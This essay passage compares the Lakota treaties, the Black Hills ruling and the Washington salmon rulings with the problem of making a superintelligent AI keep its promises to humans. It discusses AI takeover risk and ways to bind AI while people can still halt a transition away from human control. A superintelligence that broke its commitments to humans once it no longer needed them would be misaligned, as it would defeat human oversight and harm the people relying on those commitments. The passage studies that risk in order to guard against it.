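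Mohseni's model predicts this kind of failure, because a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Mohseni advises people to build mechanisms that bind AIs while people can still halt the transition to AIs that don't need humans. The Lakota case supports this advice about timing but shows its limits, because the Lakota negotiated from strength and wrote in a safeguard, yet the United States, by then the stronger side, ignored it within nine years.

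Old treaties can regain some force. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld compensation of more than $100 million for the Black Hills, but the Lakota have refused the money because they want the land. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half of the salmon catch in their traditional fishing places, and the tribes have helped manage the fishery since.

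These rulings worked because the United States had courts that could bind its own government, and enough officials who obeyed them. The tribes couldn't have enforced the treaties themselves. People who signed a treaty with a superintelligence would need something similar on its side, such as other AIs willing to enforce the treaty against it, or a commitment to keeping its promises even when it no longer needed to.
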